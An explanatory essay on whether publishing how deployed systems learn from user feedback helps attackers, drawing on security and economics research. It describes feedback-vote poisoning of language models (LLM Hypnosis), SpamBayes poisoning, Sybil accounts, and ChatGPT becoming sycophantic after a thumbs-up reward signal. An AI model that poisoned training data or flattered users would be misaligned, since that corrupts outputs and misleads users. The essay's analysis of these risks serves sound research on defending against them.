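# Does publicizing how a deployed AI learns invite the attacks that break it?

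## What a learning system can disclose, and how it can be attacked

Many AI systems keep learning from their users after release. A video site adjusts its recommendations to what visitors watch, a spam filter adjusts to the messages people mark as junk, and some chatbots adjust to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on their answers. Operators vary widely in what they tell the public about this. The social network X has published the weights its ranking formula gives to different reactions, while other operators say little more than that their systems learn.

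Disclosing how a system learns lets outsiders check it and suggest improvements, but it may also show attackers how to manipulate it. Such manipulation does happen. Users of Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot, quickly taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, which an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly counts as an attack on the bot's training data. People disagree about whether disclosure makes attacks of this kind more likely or more damaging, and the answer depends heavily on what the operator discloses.

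### How the public teaches a system

The system learns in a loop. The operator records users' behaviour, such as clicking, rating an output, or keeping or deleting a suggested edit. Software turns the record into a training signal, a number that scores an output as better or worse. Training then changes the model so that outputs scored as better become more likely. The same public uses the changed model, and their reactions start the next round. A feedback channel is any route by which people's behaviour enters this loop.

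OpenAI gave an unusually plain account of such a loop after it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. The update had added a reward signal (the score that training tries to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI considered the votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI thought the votes might have contributed, and in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) highlighted, it said that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's account involves no attacker, so ordinary people voting in good faith may have been enough to help change the model's behavior.

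A deployed model can be retrained on user feedback within hours. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, receives user feedback on its Composer agent within an hour of a suggested edit, and according to a summary on daily.dev it ships a newly trained version every five hours. For its Tab model, which suggests code as the programmer types, Cursor said it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the next batch of data. Providers of general chatbots tend to retrain on feedback only periodically. When a model is retrained every few hours, an attacker can try something in the morning and see the result by evening.

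### Five levels of disclosure

Disclosure here means making public any fact about how a system learns. It has at least five levels, each of which gives an attacker something different. The statements in the table come from an invented video site.

| What the operator discloses | What the site might publish | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system learns at all | "Our recommendations learn from you." | Conclude that an attempt is worthwhile |
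| Which signals it uses | "We use likes and replies." | Stop wasting effort on views and shares |
| How much each signal counts | "A like counts 1 and a reply 27." | Put all the effort into replies |
| Which data it uses, and when it collects them | "We retrain every Sunday on the past week's activity." | Act in the right week, or build up slowly over several |
| How it filters abuse | "We ignore accounts less than 30 days old." | Open accounts a month ahead |

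The retraining timetable can matter a lot, even though it may look like the least sensitive item. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) studied a detector for floods of hostile network traffic. Its operators retrained it every week on whatever traffic the previous week's version had let through. An attacker who added a little extra traffic, and then slightly more each week, could gradually shift what the detector classed as normal until it missed a real flood. When the extra traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector's misses rose significantly within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks to work but was harder to notice.

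Operators can also disclose some levels and withhold others. The messaging service Signal publishes the code of its apps and servers, except for the code that detects spam. In *Improving first impressions on Signal*, a post on the company's blog, jimio (2021) announced that this code would stay private because spammers "would just read it and adjust their tactics". The same post openly describes some of the signals used. A spam report sends Signal the sender's phone number and a one-time message ID, and repeated reports or automated-looking traffic can trigger a test of whether the sender is human. Signal withheld the exact logic because it expected spammers to gain most from that.

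### Gaming, poisoning and false crowds

Gaming means changing behaviour or content to get a better result from a rule, without having the quality the rule is meant to detect. A creator who ends every video with "reply if you agree" is gaming a rule that rewards replies. The request doesn't improve the video or change the rule.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the rule itself by putting misleading data into what the system learns from. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attack messages contained a large part of the dictionary. Once the filter had trained on them as spam, it scored ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail, which would probably lead a user to switch it off. The attack worked even when these messages were a small share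 of the training mail. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of attack, data poisoning, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself. Members of the public can normally carry out only data poisoning.

In a system that learns continuously, the two overlap, because the replies a creator elicits from viewers may end up in next week's training data. The O'Reilly essay classifies manipulation of search rankings as poisoning for roughly this reason.

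Votes on chatbot answers are a feedback channel too. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with an ordinary account who could write prompts and vote on the answers but could not write the answers. A few hundred interactions were enough to make small language models assert invented facts or produce insecure code in other conversations, while their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The attacker needed to know little more than that votes feed training. However, the main experiments favored the attacker, because poisoned examples made up a tenth of a training set of 2,000, a share one person could hardly reach on a service with millions of users. Hillel and colleagues reply that the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share.

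Having many voters usually limits the harm a single bad voter can do. An attacker can get around this protection with Sybil accounts, which are many accounts run by one party that pose as independent people. A person with one vote can barely move an average over 10,000 votes, but a person who controls 3,000 of those votes can move it much more easily.

Organised pressure on a learning system is not always abuse. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when users coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to work on data strikes, in which people withhold their data as leverage. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites strategies to win under-represented musicians more exposure on streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. In the playlist experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025),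 coordinated users shifted recommendations toward their goal while largely preserving everyone else's. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, treat such steering as a complement to regulation and company policy. Zhang (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years studying 43 core fans who mobilise millions of others to influence platforms' algorithms.

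Unlike a Sybil operation, these groups are made up of real people acting through their own accounts, but the difference may not be visible in the training data. A thousand fans replaying a song can leave much the same log as a thousand fake accounts, so a filter that blocks the fake accounts may also block the fans. Disclosing which actions count helps the organisers of both kinds of campaign.

### What attackers know, and what a cipher keeps secret

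The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and the design of the model. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to test defences against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can only use the system as a customer would. Most cases fall in between, and each disclosure brings an attacker closer to white-box knowledge.

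How far that helps depends on how much a black-box attacker can find out anyway. The best evidence here is on evasion attacks, which disguise an input so that a finished model misjudges it. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives two reasons why a secret design adds little security. First, insiders can leak a model, or someone can extract it from a device that runs it. Second, an attacker can train a copy on the model's answers and develop attacks against the copy. Many of those attacks also work on the original.

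Papernot's argument belongs to an old tradition. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system being used". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. They object to security by obscurity, which means relying on attackers' ignorance for protection, because it creates false confidence and keeps out the people who would have found the flaws. Huang and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning as a guideline. Designers should assume that attackers know the learning algorithm and should doubt that the features it uses will stay secret, but they can more reasonably hope to protect the training data.

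The principle still applies poorly to a system that learns from the public, because such a system has no key. A key is a short secret that its owner can quickly replace without changing the cipher, and it separates the people who may use the system from those who may not. A public feedback channel is meant to admit everyone. An operator can hide how much weight each signal gets, but every published ranking reveals a little about those weights, and replacing them after a leak changes the product for all its users.

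Hall and colleagues name two further differences. In ordinary security, a system's design is separate from the data inside it, whereas a trained model is largely a product of its data. People also game a measure once they know it has consequences, and Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this in security research. Publishing a ranking rule can therefore make it work less well, even if nobody malicious reads it, while publishing a sound cipher doesn't weaken the cipher. Cryptographers can also often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. The success of open ciphers therefore doesn't show that an open ranking rule is safe, though these differences don't make secrecy reliable either.

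### Four claims, and an example with numbers

The worry that disclosure invites attacks and the usual reply to that worry involve four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Disclosure attracts attackers. If so, attacks should rise after an operator publishes, and some should come from people who had not tried before. Popularity is a rival explanation: jimio put scammers' growing interest in Signal down to its growing number of users.
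2. Disclosure lowers attackers' costs. The thing to measure is how many accounts, actions or test queries a given effect takes, with and without the published facts.
3. Disclosure raises attackers' success. Here the effort is fixed and the effect varies, after the operator's filters have done their work. An attacker might save a week of preparation and still fail.
4. Disclosure helps defenders. Outsiders should find flaws that the operator missed, and the operator should fix them.

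On the last of these, Hall and colleagues cite the history of anonymised data. Critics had long doubted that removing names from a dataset protected the people in it, but practice changed only when researchers published working attacks that identified individuals in data from AOL, Netflix and others. Hall and colleagues also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open-source software is more secure only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

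An attacker who knows a site's ranking weights can use them either to increase an attack's effect or to reduce the effort it takes. Suppose the invented video site ranks videos by points, with 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, and an attacker can take 100 actions. Without the weights, the attacker splits the actions evenly between likes and replies and earns 1,400 points (50 from likes and 1,350 from replies). With the weights, the attacker puts all 100 actions into replies and earns 2,700 points, nearly twice as many. The informed attacker could instead match the original 1,400 points with 52 replies, saving almost half the effort.

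The gain from knowing the weights is limited. An even split earns the average weight per action and an informed attack earns the largest weight, so the gain is the largest weight divided by the average. With two signals, this ratio cannot exceed two, however unequal the weights. With more signals, it can be larger. If nine signals count 1 and a tenth counts 27, the even split earns 360 points and the informed attack still earns 2,700, or 7.5 times as much.

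The attacker could have learned the same thing by probing. They put one like on an obscure video and one reply on another, watch which video climbs, and spend the other 98 actions on replies. This earns 2,646 points, 98% of what they would have earned with the published weights. With ten signals to test, ten probes leave 90 actions for replies, which earn 2,430 points. Probing works only where results appear quickly and clearly. If an operator retrains a chatbot every few months on the votes of millions, two test votes would reveal nothing, and a published weight might help the attacker far more.

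The example also assumes that likes and replies take equal work to fake and that no filter catches them. If a convincing reply takes 30 times the work of a like, faking likes earns more points for the same effort. If a filter catches 100 replies because they come from a handful of new accounts, they earn nothing instead of 2,700 points. Critics can also see the number 27 and ask why a reply counts for so much and whether the site checks replies more carefully than likes.

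## What theory says about secrecy and openness

Security researchers and economists have both modelled what happens when people can read the rule used to judge them. Their answers conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about who is reading. Security researchers usually assume a few attackers looking for a flaw that the owner can fix, while economists usually assume a whole population, much of it honest, adjusting to a rule that the owner means to keep. A system that learns from the public faces both the attackers and the wider population.

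### Openness can help attackers and defenders equally

Programmers have long argued over whether publishing a program's source code gives more help to attackers or to the people who repair it. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argued that under ideal conditions publishing the code makes no difference in the long run.

The argument starts from how testing improves software. Testers find obvious bugs quickly and rare ones slowly. In the standard model, a large program tested for t hours fails about K/t times an hour, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours fails about once every 10,000 hours.

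Now suppose the owner hides the source code, so that every bug takes five times as long to find. The owner's 10,000 hours of testing remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours would have before. An attacker who could read the code would need about 2,000 hours to find one of the remaining bugs. Because this attacker can't read it either, the search takes five times as long, which is still about 10,000 hours.

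The two effects cancel only if the program has enough bugs for averages to hold, the bugs are independent, people find them at random, and the owner fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson did not expect real systems to meet these conditions, and most of the paper is about what happens when they don't.

Slow repair is the failure that matters most for disclosure. A study that Anderson cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time users reported them. Customers also put off installing fixes, because a fix can break a system they depend on. Anderson thought that most network attacks of the time used published flaws for which a fix already existed. In that situation, publishing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who has not yet installed the fix.

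A large number of rare bugs also favours the attacker. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to turn up. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, which leaves roughly a 99.9% chance that the attacker's bug is still there.

Other departures favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, and some vendors fix flaws only under threat of publication. Anderson noted that Windows and the open-source GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, and the extra use should have exposed and removed more of its bugs. Anderson inferred that better code or better bug reports had made up the difference for GNU/Linux. However, these figures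 are two decades old, and counts of reported flaws are a rough measure of security.

The assumption that operators will fix flaws promptly fits some parts of a learning system much better than others. If outsiders find a hole in a filter against fake accounts, the operator can close it. But a ranking rule that rewards replies will attract fake replies for as long as the operator keeps it. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* gives a similar warning about AI research. People debating whether to publish such research have borrowed conclusions from arguments over software flaws, where disclosure often favours defence. In other fields, whether disclosure favours defence depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists.

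### How much attackers learn from each attempt

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire proposes sorting cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. Rating each as low or high gives four situations.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: the facts are already known | Open source: outsiders find and fix flaws |
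| Helps attackers a lot | Military: secrecy is best | Information sharing: tell the defenders, but carefully |

Military secrecy works partly because an army knows who its defenders are and can order them to act. Disclosure is more useful when the defenders are many strangers whom nobody can contact privately or command.

How much attackers gain from a disclosure depends on what they could have learned without it. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compares two hidden defences, a pit covered with leaves and a camera. The pit may catch the first intruder, but everyone else can then see where it is. An intruder can pass the camera many times without noticing it. Secrecy therefore protects a defence best when attackers have few attempts, learn little from each, and can't easily tell one another what they learned.

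By this test, the weights of a public ranking formula are more like the pit, because probing gradually reveals them. A fake-account detector can work like the camera if the operator quietly ignores suspicious votes, but banning the accounts at once shows the attacker which behaviour gave them away. Signal publishes most of its code but withholds its spam detection, which fits this distinction quite well.

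Swire also suggests changing defences often and at random, so that each attack is effectively a first attempt. A system that retrains every few hours already changes often, but it may still reward replies after each retraining, so an attacker's main finding would still hold.

Critics doubted that anyone could apply the model reliably. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog objected that defenders will struggle to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attack. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, an exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected that people can run a program as often as they need to attack it. Swire replied that they can't always do so, for instance when the program runs on someone else's machine. Most systems that learn from the public run on the operator's machines, so the operator can limit how often each account acts and delay the results. However, an attacker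 with many accounts can get around the per-account limit.

### Announcing the test, or leaving it uncertain

Economists have studied the same choice in schools, hospitals and workplaces. Students who know the exam questions in advance are likely to learn those answers and little else, but some may not study at all if the teacher reveals nothing. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyzes the problem using the example of drivers and police.

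Suppose that police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and that drivers gain $5 from each mile they speed. If the fine is $30 and the police hide, each mile carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine, or an expected cost of $3, so drivers speed everywhere. The police would do better to announce where they are, because drivers would then slow down on those 10 miles. If the fine is $60, the expected cost rises to $6 a mile, so drivers don't speed anywhere while the police hide. If the police announced their position, drivers would speed on the other 90 miles.

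Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard, because a vague threat of being tested is too weak to motivate them, just as the $30 fine was too weak to deter the drivers.

The same reasoning suggests that secret checks work less well against fake accounts. An established creator who could lose a channel with a million followers faces a large penalty, so uncertainty about what the site checks may keep that person honest on every signal. Someone running throwaway accounts loses very little when the site catches one, so secret checks may still catch that person but are unlikely to deter the attempt.

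Operators can also publish the criteria and hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker with two tasks whose employer wants effort on both. Only the worker knows which task is easier, and under a simple published pay formula the worker puts too much effort into that task. The employer instead announces two formulas, each favouring a different task, and chooses between them at random, so the worker doesn't know which one will apply.

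The invented video site shows why this can work. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether a reply earns 27 points and a like earns 1, or the reverse. A creator who puts all 100 actions into replies earns either 2,700 points or 100, while one who splits them evenly between replies and likes earns 1,400 either way. Both strategies average 1,400 points, so a creator who dislikes risk will split the actions evenly.

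However, the employer must pay the worker more for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak, or if the employer cares too little about balance. Uncertain weights beat every published scheme they consider when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance precisely.

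Ederer and colleagues mention US law schools as a case where published weights seem to have encouraged gaming. *U.S. News* ranked the schools by a formula with published weights, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' job placement. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates.

A law school has only one ranking at stake, so it has good reason to avoid risk. A spammer who runs a thousand campaigns cares mainly about the average result, so random weights would change their behaviour much less. The two all-or-nothing outcomes in the video example would average out over that many campaigns.

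### When hiding a cutoff causes errors

Strategic classification is the study of rules for classifying people who can spend money or effort to change the features those rules use. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but applicants can open extra credit cards to improve their scores without becoming any more likely to repay.

In the formal model, *x* is a person's true features and *h*(*x*) is whether that person really qualifies. The bank chooses a rule *f*, which gives +1 to those it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. Changing one's features from *x* to *u* has a cost, *c*(*x*, *u*), and each person picks the *u* that maximizes *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so nobody makes a change whose cost is above 2. The bank's strategic error is the share of people for whom its decision on the features they picked, *f*(*u*), differs from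 *h*(*x*).

In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people at 0.5 or above are qualified. Raising a score by up to 0.2 is worth the effort for anyone, but it doesn't change whether they are qualified.

| Cutoff | How people respond | Who is misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, published | Those from 0.3 to 0.5 raise their scores | 20%: unqualified people pass |
| 0.7, published | Those from 0.5 to 0.7 raise their scores | Nobody |
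| 0.7, secret, but people believe it is 0.5 | Those from 0.3 to 0.5 raise their scores to 0.5, in vain | 20%: qualified people from 0.5 to 0.7 fail |
| 0.5, secret, and nobody games it | Nobody changes anything | Nobody |

If the bank publishes a cutoff of 0.5, its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points once applicants respond. Researchers have measured losses of this kind from transparency in a field experiment in Kenya. The bank can avoid the loss by publishing a cutoff of 0.7 instead, but then two-fifths of the qualified applicants must pay to prove that they are qualified.

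Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when a bank designs such a raised cutoff and then keeps it secret. Applicants don't stop gaming. They guess the rule from what happened to people they know, and they respond to the guess. Write err(*f*, *g*) for the bank's error when it uses *f* and people respond to their guess *g*. The price of opacity is then

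err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*),

or the error with the rule hidden minus the error with the same rule published. It is +20 points for the cutoff of 0.7 that people believe to be 0.5. It is −20 points for the cutoff of 0.5 that nobody games, because publishing that rule would have let in the unqualified.

A small mistake in people's guesses can produce a large error. Suppose the secret cutoff is 0.7 and people believe it is 0.69. Only 1% of people score between the two. But everyone from 0.5 up to 0.69 improves only to 0.69, and those already at 0.69 or just above it stay where they are. All of them fail, so 20% of the population is misjudged. Guessing too high does far less harm. If people believe the cutoff is 0.71, those from 0.51 upwards overshoot slightly and pass, and only the 1% between 0.50 and 0.51 give up and fail.

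Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set as the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. They prove that the price of opacity is positive if this set's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error. Hiding the rule can correct a decision only where the published rule would have been wrong, so the corrections can't exceed the published rule's error. If the set is more than twice that size, secrecy must cause errors for more than half of the people in it, so the new errors outnumber the corrections.

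With the cutoff of 0.7, the error is zero when the rule is published, so any wrong guess that changes someone's result means secrecy increases the error. With the cutoff of 0.5, the error under publication is 20%, and the theorem guarantees that secrecy increases it only if the enlargement set exceeds 40%.

Ghalme and colleagues then ran simulations on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending site. Each simulated applicant learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 results. With the smallest samples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed a published rule failed the hidden one.

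Applicants with few connections on the site fared worst. One would have been approved without changing anything, but almost all of that person's contacts had been refused. Misled by this sample, the applicant changed features and was refused too. The responses were simulated, and the study treated Prosper's own risk grades as the truth about who was creditworthy, so the figures show how the mechanism works on realistic data rather than how borrowers behave.

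Ghalme and colleagues recommend transparency wherever the price of opacity is positive. They compare a hidden rule with the same rule published, but an operator could choose a different rule if it planned to keep it secret. In the example, a secret 0.5 that nobody games is as accurate as a published 0.7 and spares qualified people the expense of gaming. The difficulty is predicting what people will guess the rule to be. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank could train against people's responses to its secret rule if it knew exactly what those responses would be, but in practice a bank that hides its rule knows little about how applicants will respond.

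### Telling people part of the rule

An operator can also disclose only some information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that people share a belief about which rules the operator might be using. The operator can truthfully rule out some of these rules without revealing which one it uses. They show that this can make the operator's decisions more accurate, even though it also makes the rule easier to game.

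The cutoff example suggests why. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.7 and the bank says only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Cautious applicants aim for 0.7. Everyone who is qualified can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank misjudges no one, even though it hasn't published the exact figure. But if applicants aim for 0.6, all the qualified people below 0.7 fail, and the error returns to 20%. The value of a partial disclosure therefore depends on how people are likely to respond to it, and a vague range may hurt confident or poorly advised applicants.

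### When users steer a system together

In strategic classification, people change their features for their own benefit, but users sometimes change their behaviour to alter what a system shows others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

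Fedorova and colleagues model a platform that can't learn everyone's tastes in full and keeps only the strongest patterns in its table of ratings. Each pattern has a weight, called a singular value, which grows with the number of people who share a taste and the strength of their ratings. A small group's unusual tastes may have too little weight for the platform to keep. The platform then recommends popular items that the group's members don't want.

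Imagine a book site with four popular books, each of which has 25 fans who rate it 10 and ignore everything else. Another four readers rate one niche book 10. Each popular book's pattern has a weight of 50 (the square root of 25 × 10²), and the niche pattern has a weight of 20. If the site discards patterns with a weight below 30, it recommends a popular book to the four niche readers.

Now 12 fans of popular books, three from each group, agree to rate the niche book 8 although they have no interest in it. This raises the weakest pattern in the table to about 32, so the site keeps it and the niche readers get their book. The 12 helpers still get their favourites because they rated those 10.

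Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign of this kind succeeds if it meets two conditions. The helpers' rating must be lower than any rating a majority user gives a favourite, or the site may misclassify helpers as niche readers. The added ratings must also lift the niche pattern over the threshold, after a deduction for the overlap the helpers create between niche and popular books. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the example, they guarantee success with 24 helpers, but a direct calculation shows that 12 are enough.

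The platform can gain too. It now serves four more readers well, if it values accurate recommendations, or has 12 extra ratings from the helpers, if it values engagement. The extra ratings would be worth less to a platform whose advertisers care whether the interest is sincere.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign on data from the book site Goodreads, using a small language model as the recommender. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. However, the campaign was unusually large, enlisting 80% of the users who mainly read popular books.

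To choose the right rating, the helpers need to estimate the platform's threshold and how tastes divide. Fedorova and colleagues prove that estimates are enough if the errors are small enough. Publishing this information would therefore help a campaign for a neglected author and one person running all 12 accounts equally.

### Publicity, probing and retraining

Most of these models leave out retraining. In strategic classification, the bank learns its rule from honest data and never retrains on the scores that people later game. Fedorova and colleagues let users' behaviour shape what the platform learns, but only for a single round. None of the models therefore covers an attacker who poisons a system a little at a time, as in the attack on the network detector that was retrained weekly.

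These models also reveal little about whether publicity attracts new attackers. Lazear, Ederer and colleagues, and Ghalme and colleagues all fix the population that might game a rule before anyone decides whether to publish it. In their models, publication can change how those people behave but can't bring in others. In practice, new attackers do sometimes appear after publication. Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs, which drew little outside attention for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

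Broader evidence comes from software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure of flaws by their finders with limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. But full disclosure reveals to attackers both that a flaw exists and how to use it, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. Attempts at secrecy can attract attention too. When Citibank sought a court order in 2003 to stop Anderson and two colleagues from discussing flaws in cash machines, the three researchers published their report before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

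The theory only partly covers probing. Swire allows for attackers who learn from repeated attempts but does not quantify how much they learn. The applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' model learn from a fixed sample of other people's results and then act once, whereas a real attacker can choose what to test. Someone able to submit test applications with any score from 0 to 1 could try 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Five tests would locate the cutoff to within about 0.03.

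If that person shares the finding and everyone aims for the top of the remaining range, the effect depends on which cutoff the bank was hiding. If the cutoff was 0.7 and people had believed it was 0.5, the error falls from 20% to about 2%, because qualified people now know how high to aim. If the cutoff was 0.5 and nobody had gamed it, the error rises from zero to 20%.

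## What people do once they are told the scoring rule

Theory can predict that people will adapt to a published rule, but not how much accuracy the operator will lose as a result. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured this loss with 1,557 people in Kenya. An algorithm scored the participants on how they used their phones, and the researchers showed the formula to only some of them. There is also evidence from a real government programme in Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for welfare.

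### A phone app that paid for a good score

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app grants or refuses small loans based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app instead estimated other facts about its users, such as their income or intelligence test score, and paid them according to the estimate.

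The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level, and gave each participant a new challenge every week. In the last stage of the experiment, a typical challenge offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. The prediction came from a weighted sum of at most three behaviours, so small changes in behaviour produced small changes in pay.

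Some participants saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw a calculator that showed what they would earn and the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings more for every ten calls and 1 shilling less for every ten texts. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example of a challenge that lists calls, texts and app use as the basis for the guess. Participants without the formula therefore knew that the app was scoring them and had some idea of which behavior counted. The experiment measures the harm from also revealing the exact weights.

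Participants had to accept each week's challenge before the app showed them what it was, so seeing a formula couldn't influence who accepted. This makes the comparison between the two groups fairer, but it also means the experiment can't show whether publishing a formula attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away.

### What it costs to fake each behaviour

The researchers first had to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks the app paid everyone a flat amount, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks it rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so they could attribute the average change to the reward.

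They assumed that moving a behaviour *d* actions away from its normal level costs a person ½*cd*², where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to fake. The first extra text therefore costs almost nothing, and each further one costs a little more. Someone who earns *β* cents per action stops when the next action would cost *β* cents, at *d* = *β*/*c*. The table applies this formula to the estimated costs.

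| Behaviour | Estimated cost, *c* | Extra actions for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Behaviours that depend on other people were generally harder to fake, and participants could hardly change the average length of their evening calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill at gaming the scoring rule found faking about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The assumed formula for the difficulty of faking fitted the data reasonably well, although participants responded less to deductions than to rewards.

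### A rule that expects people to game it

A linear rule pays person *i* the amount *α* + *β*′*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ lists the person's normal behaviours, *β* lists the weight on each, and *α* is a constant. Let *y*ᵢ be the payment the person ought to get, given their true income or test score. The standard method chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of

(*y*ᵢ − *α* − *β*′*x*ᵢ)².

This assumes that people will go on behaving normally after the rule takes effect. The strategy-robust method replaces normal behaviour with the behaviour the rule will provoke, and minimises the average of

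(*y*ᵢ − *α* − *β*′(*x*ᵢ + *C*ᵢ⁻¹*β*))².

Here *C*ᵢ is a table of the person's costs of faking each behaviour, and *C*ᵢ⁻¹*β* extends *β*/*c* from the previous section to several behaviours. The operator doesn't know each person's costs, so the method averages over the range of gaming ability seen in the earlier challenges.

Gaming harms accuracy when some people do it more than others. If everyone does it equally, the operator can lower *α* to compensate. Suppose a rule pays 2 cents per text, and two people with the same income normally send the same number of texts, but one finds faking twice as easy as the other. The one who finds it harder sends 57 extra texts and earns $1.14 from them, while the other sends 114 and earns $2.29, so the rule now pays them different amounts despite their equal incomes.

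Halving the weight to 1 cent shrinks this false gap to about 29 cents, a quarter of what it was, because people send fewer extra texts and each one counts for less. A real difference of 50 texts shrinks only by half, from $1 to 50 cents. So reducing the weight on an easily faked behaviour removes more noise than information, at least up to a point.

The standard income formula added 0.63 cents for each call a person made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text they sent, because high earners in the sample tended to call more and text less. The robust formula still added 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text. It also ignored incoming texts, which the standard formula had rewarded slightly, and used evening texts instead because they were somewhat harder to fake.

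A simpler defence is to drop the behaviours that are easiest to fake. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, this made formulas harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because some easily faked behaviours still carried useful information.

### How much accuracy publication cost

Participants who saw the standard income formula made about 14 more calls than in ordinary weeks and sent about 17 fewer texts. Both changes raised their pay, although the estimates are imprecise. Those who had to guess the formula made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, which would have lowered their pay. Across all the formulas, 75% of the estimated changes were in the profitable direction when participants could see the formula, compared with 39% when they couldn't.

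The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them. The table gives the average error across all eight targets, which also included marital status, technical skill and several measures of phone activity.

| | Formula secret | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised the error by 23%, an increase the researchers call the cost of transparency. Publishing the robust rule instead would have limited the increase to 9.3%, measured against the secret standard rule. The robust rule also did at least as well as the standard one when kept secret, so it is a reasonable precaution for an operator who doesn't plan to publish but fears a leak.

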